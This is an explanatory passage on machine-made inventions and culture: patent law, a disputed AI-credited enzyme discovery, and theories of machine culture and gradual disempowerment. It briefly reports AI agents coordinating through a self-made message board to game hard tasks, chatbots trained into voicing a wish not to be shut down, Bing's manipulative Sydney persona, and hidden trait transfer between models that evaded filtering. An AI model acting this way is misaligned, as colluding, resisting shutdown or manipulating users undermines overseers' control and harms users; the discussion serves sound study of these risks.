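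The engineer may get her patent anyway, because the USPTO generally presumes that the people named on the application are the real inventors, and examiners don't routinely ask for a record of the prompts. But if she later sues a competitor for copying the valve, its lawyers can demand the agent's logs and argue that the patent is invalid because no person conceived the invention.

### Should machine-made inventions get patents?

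Thaler told the American judges that patents on machine-made inventions would encourage innovation. They called his policy arguments speculative and said the statute gave the court no basis for following them. A legislature could still consider them.

Patents are less necessary as an incentive when inventing is cheap. In the Berkeley tests of OpenEvolve, no search cost more than $20, and few people would need the promise of a 20-year monopoly to spend that much. But finding a design is often the smallest expense. A new drug needs years of trials, and a set of masks for the newest chips costs over $30 million. A company may not pay for these if competitors can copy the result the day it goes on sale. This is a reason to protect that investment, but a legislature could also do so with a shorter right that doesn't depend on who had the idea.

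Thaler's other argument was that without patents, companies would keep machine-made inventions secret. That is plausible for manufacturing methods and anything else customers can't see. A visible design like the valve can't be kept secret once the product is on sale. A company can also avoid the problem by naming an employee as the inventor. The public can then read the design, but may get a false account of who made it. A published design is also less useful to readers if they could get a similar one by giving their own agent the same page.

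Patents could also concentrate ownership. At $20 a search, a company with a million dollars could run 50,000 searches and apply for patents on the best results, while a small workshop could afford perhaps a hundred searches. The workshop's own designs might then infringe someone else's patent. Defenders of patents reply that small firms without factories need patents most, because otherwise a large manufacturer can copy their products. Patent offices could limit this concentration by applying another requirement, that an invention must not be obvious to a skilled person in the field. If skilled people all have agents, a design that any agent could find in an afternoon might count as obvious, whoever is named as the inventor.

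Refusing patents on machine-made designs could lead companies to publish them in bulk instead. A patent requires an invention to be new compared with the "prior art", which is everything already public. A company that can't patent its machine's designs could publish millions of them to stop its rivals from patenting anything similar. This would keep many ideas free for everyone to use. It could also deny a patent to someone who spent years making a device work, because a paragraph nobody had read already described it. The usual reply is that a publication counts against a patent on the same device only if a skilled reader could make the device from it, so vague machine-written text shouldn't block much. But someone still has to check whether the text meets that test, and OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts show how quickly a machine can produce more than experts can read.

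### An enzyme system with two claimed discoverers

Scientists get credit mainly by publishing first, and no office checks their claims to have made a discovery alone. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

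Anthropic's scientists used about 950 AI agents to search a DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the agents found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes in 21 hours and selected 20 to examine more closely. One agent found a string of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were beside two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein. People then did the laboratory experiments, and Anthropic named the system ART. Nobody yet knows what it does, and other scientists had not reviewed the results.

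According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, and claimed only that Claude seemed to be the first to recognise key features of the wider system.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that too. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian report based on one in the New York Times, says that he and his colleagues had studied these enzymes for four years. Mestre says he first found them in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. The group had not published this work, but he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript to Claude. He told the Anadolu news agency that Claude could also read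 parts of his Google Drive and Slack messages, according to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026). He also says the two groups found the same genes in the same viruses.

In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, he says that he is not accusing the company of taking his group's work on purpose, and that he could not prove it. He thinks information about his work may have reached the model in training, or the search may have involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. He finds the second explanation more plausible.

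Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists cannot see them and that it knows of no earlier publication describing ART. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work. The overlap alone doesn't prove a leak. Mestre says his group had analysed the same data from a 2022 experiment that Claude is supposed to have found by itself, and two groups that study the same data may well notice the same thing. An outside expert could get better evidence than either side's statements by searching the training data for text from his drafts and reading the agents' logs.

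Mestre's second explanation doesn't require a leak. People chose the type of enzyme, and he says experts had already prepared the dataset. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, counted four senior molecular biologists and other experts among the six authors. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still thinks something has changed, because the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting. Both points fit Anthropic's list of who did what, but "autonomously" somewhat overstates the agents' independence.

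The dispute could also matter in patent law. Nobody can patent a natural DNA sequence itself in the United States, but a new way of editing genes with ART could qualify. If Anthropic applied for a patent on something its agents worked out, a challenger could cite the company's phrase "only high-level direction" as evidence that no person conceived it.

Whether the Copenhagen group can still get a US patent might depend on where Claude got the idea. Anthropic's publication counts as prior art against the group, but US law makes a one-year exception if the published material came directly or indirectly from the inventor. If Claude learned of the system from Mestre's drafts, his group might still have time to apply. If Claude found it independently, the group is too late to patent anything the publication describes.

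Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate to give unpublished results to such tools. Mestre is already winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other companies' models, but he will also have to trust what those companies say they do with his drafts.

### Who decides, in law and in practice

Legislatures define who can be an inventor, and judges interpret the definition. Courts in Washington, London and Karlsruhe have all ruled that an inventor must be a person. But the applicant names the inventor, and the USPTO normally accepts the name given. If no person conceived the design, an applicant who says so gets no patent, while one who names the engineer probably gets one, at least until someone challenges it in court. The company also decides whether to apply for a patent, publish the design or keep it secret.

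Whoever gives the first public account has a large advantage in getting scientific credit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described ART to the UN Security Council on the day of the announcement. Mestre's account appeared in the press several days later. Other biologists will have to compare the two groups' work before anyone can settle who deserves the credit.

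## Theories of how machines change the spread of ideas

Patent law focuses on who had an idea, while researchers who study cultural evolution are more interested in how the idea spreads. Four theories describe how machines change this process. They differ on how much machines choose which ideas spread, and on whether people could regain control of that choice.

### Machine culture

In *Machine culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues use the term "machine culture" for culture that machines generate or pass on. They define culture as any information people get from one another that can affect what they do, from a bread recipe to a way of designing bridges. They argue that machines now take part in the variation, transmission and selection of culture.

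Machines add variation partly by trying far more things than people can. Thomas Edison tested over 6,000 materials for the filament of his light bulb. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It started without any human games, so it wasn't limited by what earlier players believed. People rarely have time to start from nothing and mostly build on what others handed down.

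Machines change how ideas are passed on because they can store and transmit much more detail than people, who have to compress what they know into rules and theories that others can learn. With a program like AlphaFold, scientists might spend more time measuring protein structures for the next model to learn from, and less time refining and teaching theories about how atoms interact.

Ranking programs affect which ideas people see, and people in turn select machines by rating their answers during training or by buying the cheaper one. Training on human ratings has unintentionally made some chatbots more likely to express strong political views or a wish not to be shut down. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Machine culture*, adds that the models people select then talk to people on a huge scale, which affects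 what those people want from the next model.

The main difficulty is separating the machines' influence from people's own choices. Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of "filter bubbles", in which people see only opinions like their own. Researchers first attributed these bubbles to ranking programs, but later found that users' choices mattered too.

A machine may also find an idea that people were about to find anyway. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, discuss how often people working separately make the same discovery at almost the same time. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed telephone patents on the same day in 1876. Guilbeault and colleagues think this happens because ideas already in circulation put certain discoveries within many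 people's reach.

Experiments with a comparison group can answer the first objection. The transmission experiment that Brinkmann later led, for example, compared populations with and without machines. The second is harder to settle, because nobody can independently rediscover an idea after reading about it. But companies keep some machine-made methods secret. If people outside those companies soon found most of the methods without machines, that would count against the claim that machines can send culture in new directions, and suggest that they only speed up discoveries people would have made anyway.

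### Large models as a social technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They think it is a mistake to treat the models as intelligent agents.

A large model condenses a vast amount of human work, imperfectly, into a form that people can use, much as a market price condenses information about supply. If frost destroys half the coffee crop, the price rises, and a café owner in Oslo buys less coffee without having heard about the frost. The price is useful even though it leaves out almost everything about the harvest. Farrell and colleagues say that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, along with the people who rated the model's answers.

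They reserve the word "agent" for something that acts on a changing world, revises its picture of that world as evidence comes in, and forms new goals. They accept that an artificial system might do this one day, but in 2025 they thought existing systems were very far from it and that making large models bigger would not help.

Comparing large models with earlier technologies raises the question of who gains and who loses. Writers and publishers need each other, but each does better if the other works for less. The companies that own large models have a similar relationship with the people whose work the models condense. Models are most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones, so they might make culture more uniform. Earlier technologies caused similar problems, and people responded with libel laws, peer review and insurance for bank deposits. Farrell and colleagues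 stress that these remedies took long and deliberate effort.

Events since 2025 challenge this account. Coding agents already act on a world and learn from it, at least in a limited way. Guilbeault and colleagues also mention the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents found one another, set up a message board and worked together to do better on very hard or impossible tasks. Evans co-wrote both papers. The newer one keeps the comparison with print and markets but also calls a model "a new actor" in the culture it was built to describe.

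A defender can answer that a system can behave in surprising ways without having goals of its own. Markets produce bubbles and crashes that nobody planned, and the agents in the July attack were pursuing a score that people had set. This answer works well for goals but is weaker for ideas, because when a search loop tests a million designs, the results contain information that was not in anything people had written. The loop therefore does more than reorganise what people have made.

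If a system took up a question nobody had given it, collected new evidence and changed its aims as a result, that would be strong evidence against the view of Farrell and colleagues.

### Blackmore's third replicator

In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed the word "meme" for a unit of culture that spreads by imitation, much as a gene spreads by reproduction. The psychologist Susan Blackmore developed the idea into a theory of culture called memetics, which treats both genes and memes as replicators. In a 2008 talk she argued that a third replicator was appearing, which she called "temes". Temes are digital information that machines copy, vary and select without people. She warned that they would evolve in ways that helped them spread, whether or not they benefited people.

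A replicator must meet three conditions: something copies it, the copies sometimes differ in ways that later copies inherit, and those differences affect how many more copies are made. A chain letter meets all three. A version that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain may get more copies than one without the threat, even though neither benefits its readers.

The copying also has to be accurate enough. Suppose an idea has 100 parts and each part has a 99% chance of surviving a copy intact. The chance that the whole idea survives is

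0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If an idea has 100 parts and each part has a 99% chance of being copied correctly, people must copy the intact version at least 2.7 times as often as the damaged ones to keep errors from building up faster than selection can remove them. If each part has a 99.99% chance of being copied correctly, an advantage of about 1% is enough. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out this limit for molecules in 1971.

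Critics of memetics say that people usually copy ideas too inexactly for the theory to work. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and others argue that people rebuild ideas from what they saw or heard rather than really copying them, and that the results resemble one another because people's minds and circumstances do. This objection doesn't apply when a computer copies a file exactly, but a language model that paraphrases a page is closer to Sperber's description.

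Critics also complain that nobody can say what counts as one meme. It could be a song, its chorus or the first four notes. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) treats this as a matter of how closely one looks, since memes can contain smaller memes. Defenders point out that biologists also argue about where a gene begins and ends, and still find the concept useful. In software, a programming trick that appears in thousands of files has no definite length, even though each file does.

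The most serious criticism is that memetics leaves out human choice. People have reasons for adopting an idea, think about where it may lead and sometimes reject it. Blackmore answers that choosing is one way selection happens, and that the ideas people already hold shape their choices. Her answer fits choice into the theory but doesn't show that an idea spreads for its own benefit. The designs in a search loop meet the formal conditions. But they survive by scoring well on a test that people wrote, and the whole population disappears if someone stops the run.

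An experiment cited by Guilbeault and colleagues comes closer to what Blackmore had in mind. Cloud and colleagues (2026) trained one language model on another's output. The second model picked up a preference from the first even when the output was only sequences of numbers, and filtering out anything related to the preference did not prevent this. So a trait can pass between machines in a form that people can't recognise. But people chose which model would learn from which, and the experiment doesn't show that the trait made further copies of itself more likely.

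If Blackmore's theory is right, some patterns should become more common across generations of models even though they don't help users or the companies that run the models. If researchers looked for such patterns in training data and machine-written code and found that they always died out, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

### When culture no longer needs people

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without a sudden takeover by machines. Sahoo develops the argument about culture in *Memetic Capture* (2026).

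Sahoo starts from the fact that ideas have always needed people to carry them. A practice that ruins its community tends to disappear with that community. Sahoo calls this dependence a "weak but real guardrail". If machines can invent ideas, choose among them and pass them on, a harmful idea can survive without a healthy community of people. He uses the term "memetic capture" for the later stages of this process, when culture no longer mainly serves people and they can't tell that anything is wrong.

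Sahoo thinks they would fail to notice because culture shapes what people want. Unlike someone who loses a job, someone whose tastes have slowly changed may feel no loss. He therefore doubts that boycotts or elections would be enough, and proposes that citizens' assemblies approve each new kind of cultural AI before companies release it.

His small-scale example of capture is Sydney, a moody and manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in early 2023. Articles and posts about Sydney became training data for later models, and he says users could easily get other companies' models to act the same way. But people wrote those articles and posts because they found Sydney fascinating, so the case is clearer evidence of a loop between people and machines than of machines taking over.

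One reply to Sahoo is that the old guardrail never protected people much. Tobacco killed many of its users but still spread for centuries, because most smokers lived long enough to pass on the habit. A defender could point out that smoking eventually declined in many countries because people cared about the deaths. Machines also still depend on people, who pay for them and decide which to keep. This protection would weaken if AI agents made more of these choices, as they already do with software libraries.

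The theory is also difficult to test. If people can't recognise capture, their contentment is no evidence against it, and any change in taste might be a symptom. Sahoo tries to solve this with an index of human influence, a weighted average of four numbers between 0 and 1:

- production, the share of people's attention that goes to works made mainly by people
- selection, the share of decisions about what to distribute that people meaningfully oversee
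- participation, the share of social time that people spend with other people
- diversity, the variety of machine-made culture compared with that of human culture.

With equal weights, a country that scored 0.5, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.7 would get 0.6 overall.

The index mostly measures how much machines do, not how much influence people have. For example, an editor counts as overseeing a ranking program only if she overrules it often enough. If the program gets better at following her wishes, she will overrule it less and the country's score may fall. Sahoo recognises that a community's score might also drop if it freely chooses a larger role for machines.

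A better test would be to look at fields where machines already produce and select nearly everything, and check whether the results still change when people's wishes do. If the results kept changing with people's wishes for decades, human carriers would seem to matter much less than Sahoo and Kulveit believe.

### Whose choice is it?

Suppose engineers write an evaluator, and a program uses it to discard all but one of a million designs. Brinkmann and colleagues would count this as selection by a machine, as they do when a program ranks posts. On the social-technology view, the program looks more like a tax office applying a law that a parliament passed. Blackmore's theory covers only which designs get copied. Sahoo would ask whether anyone could overrule the program.

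Some of this disagreement is about the word "selection", which in evolutionary theory doesn't require anyone to choose. A cold winter, for example, selects for thick fur. But there is also a practical test of how much a machine contributes: give several machines the same candidates and instructions. If the instruction is to keep the lightest bracket that can hold 50 kilograms, every machine that works properly will keep the same one, so the engineers made the choice. If the instruction is to keep the most promising bracket, different language models may keep different ones. That difference comes from the models and the companies that trained them.

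Han and colleagues review experiments in which people became more likely to cheat when they could delegate a task to a machine. Participants preferred to have the machine cheat without telling it to. Giving a vague instruction can therefore be a choice, and calling the result the machine's choice would excuse the person who arranged it.

Delegation can also help people do what they intend. In other experiments that Han and colleagues describe, a group had to reach a shared target or risk losing money. Groups succeeded more often when each member chose or programmed an agent in advance, perhaps because nobody could react in anger halfway through. But most participants said they would rather have played the game themselves.

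### Can people change their minds?

Handing decisions to machines would matter less if people could easily reverse them, but a decision gets harder to reverse as more things come to depend on its result. Jansson cites the QWERTY keyboard, which survived several attempts to replace it with more efficient designs because people had already learned to type on it. Similarly, many neighbouring countries still have railway tracks of different widths.

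A better standard can fail even when everyone would gain from switching together. Suppose the old standard is worth 10 points to a user, multiplied by the share of other people who use it, and the new one is worth 12 points multiplied by its own share. If x is the share who have switched, it pays to join them only when

12x > 10(1 − x), or x > 45%.

Agents that translate between the two standards would change this figure, but agents that make software easier to rewrite wouldn't, because the loss comes from using a different standard from everyone else. A determined minority might also get the whole group to switch. Guilbeault and colleagues cite research in which a quarter of a group or less could overturn a social norm, though the exact threshold is disputed.

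In 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Most Swedish cars were imported and had the steering wheel on the left, which made it hard to see past the car in front when overtaking. Any driver could see the danger, and one government could make everybody switch at once. No single authority could do that for AI models used worldwide. Farrell and colleagues would expect people to build new institutions, as they did for print and banking. Sahoo worries that people would first have to see that something was wrong.

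People also need to remember the alternative. If scientists stopped teaching a theory because a model made better predictions, each retirement would leave fewer people who could work without the model. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that machines could easily work out such theories again when needed, but people would then depend on machines to recover the theories they need to work without the model.
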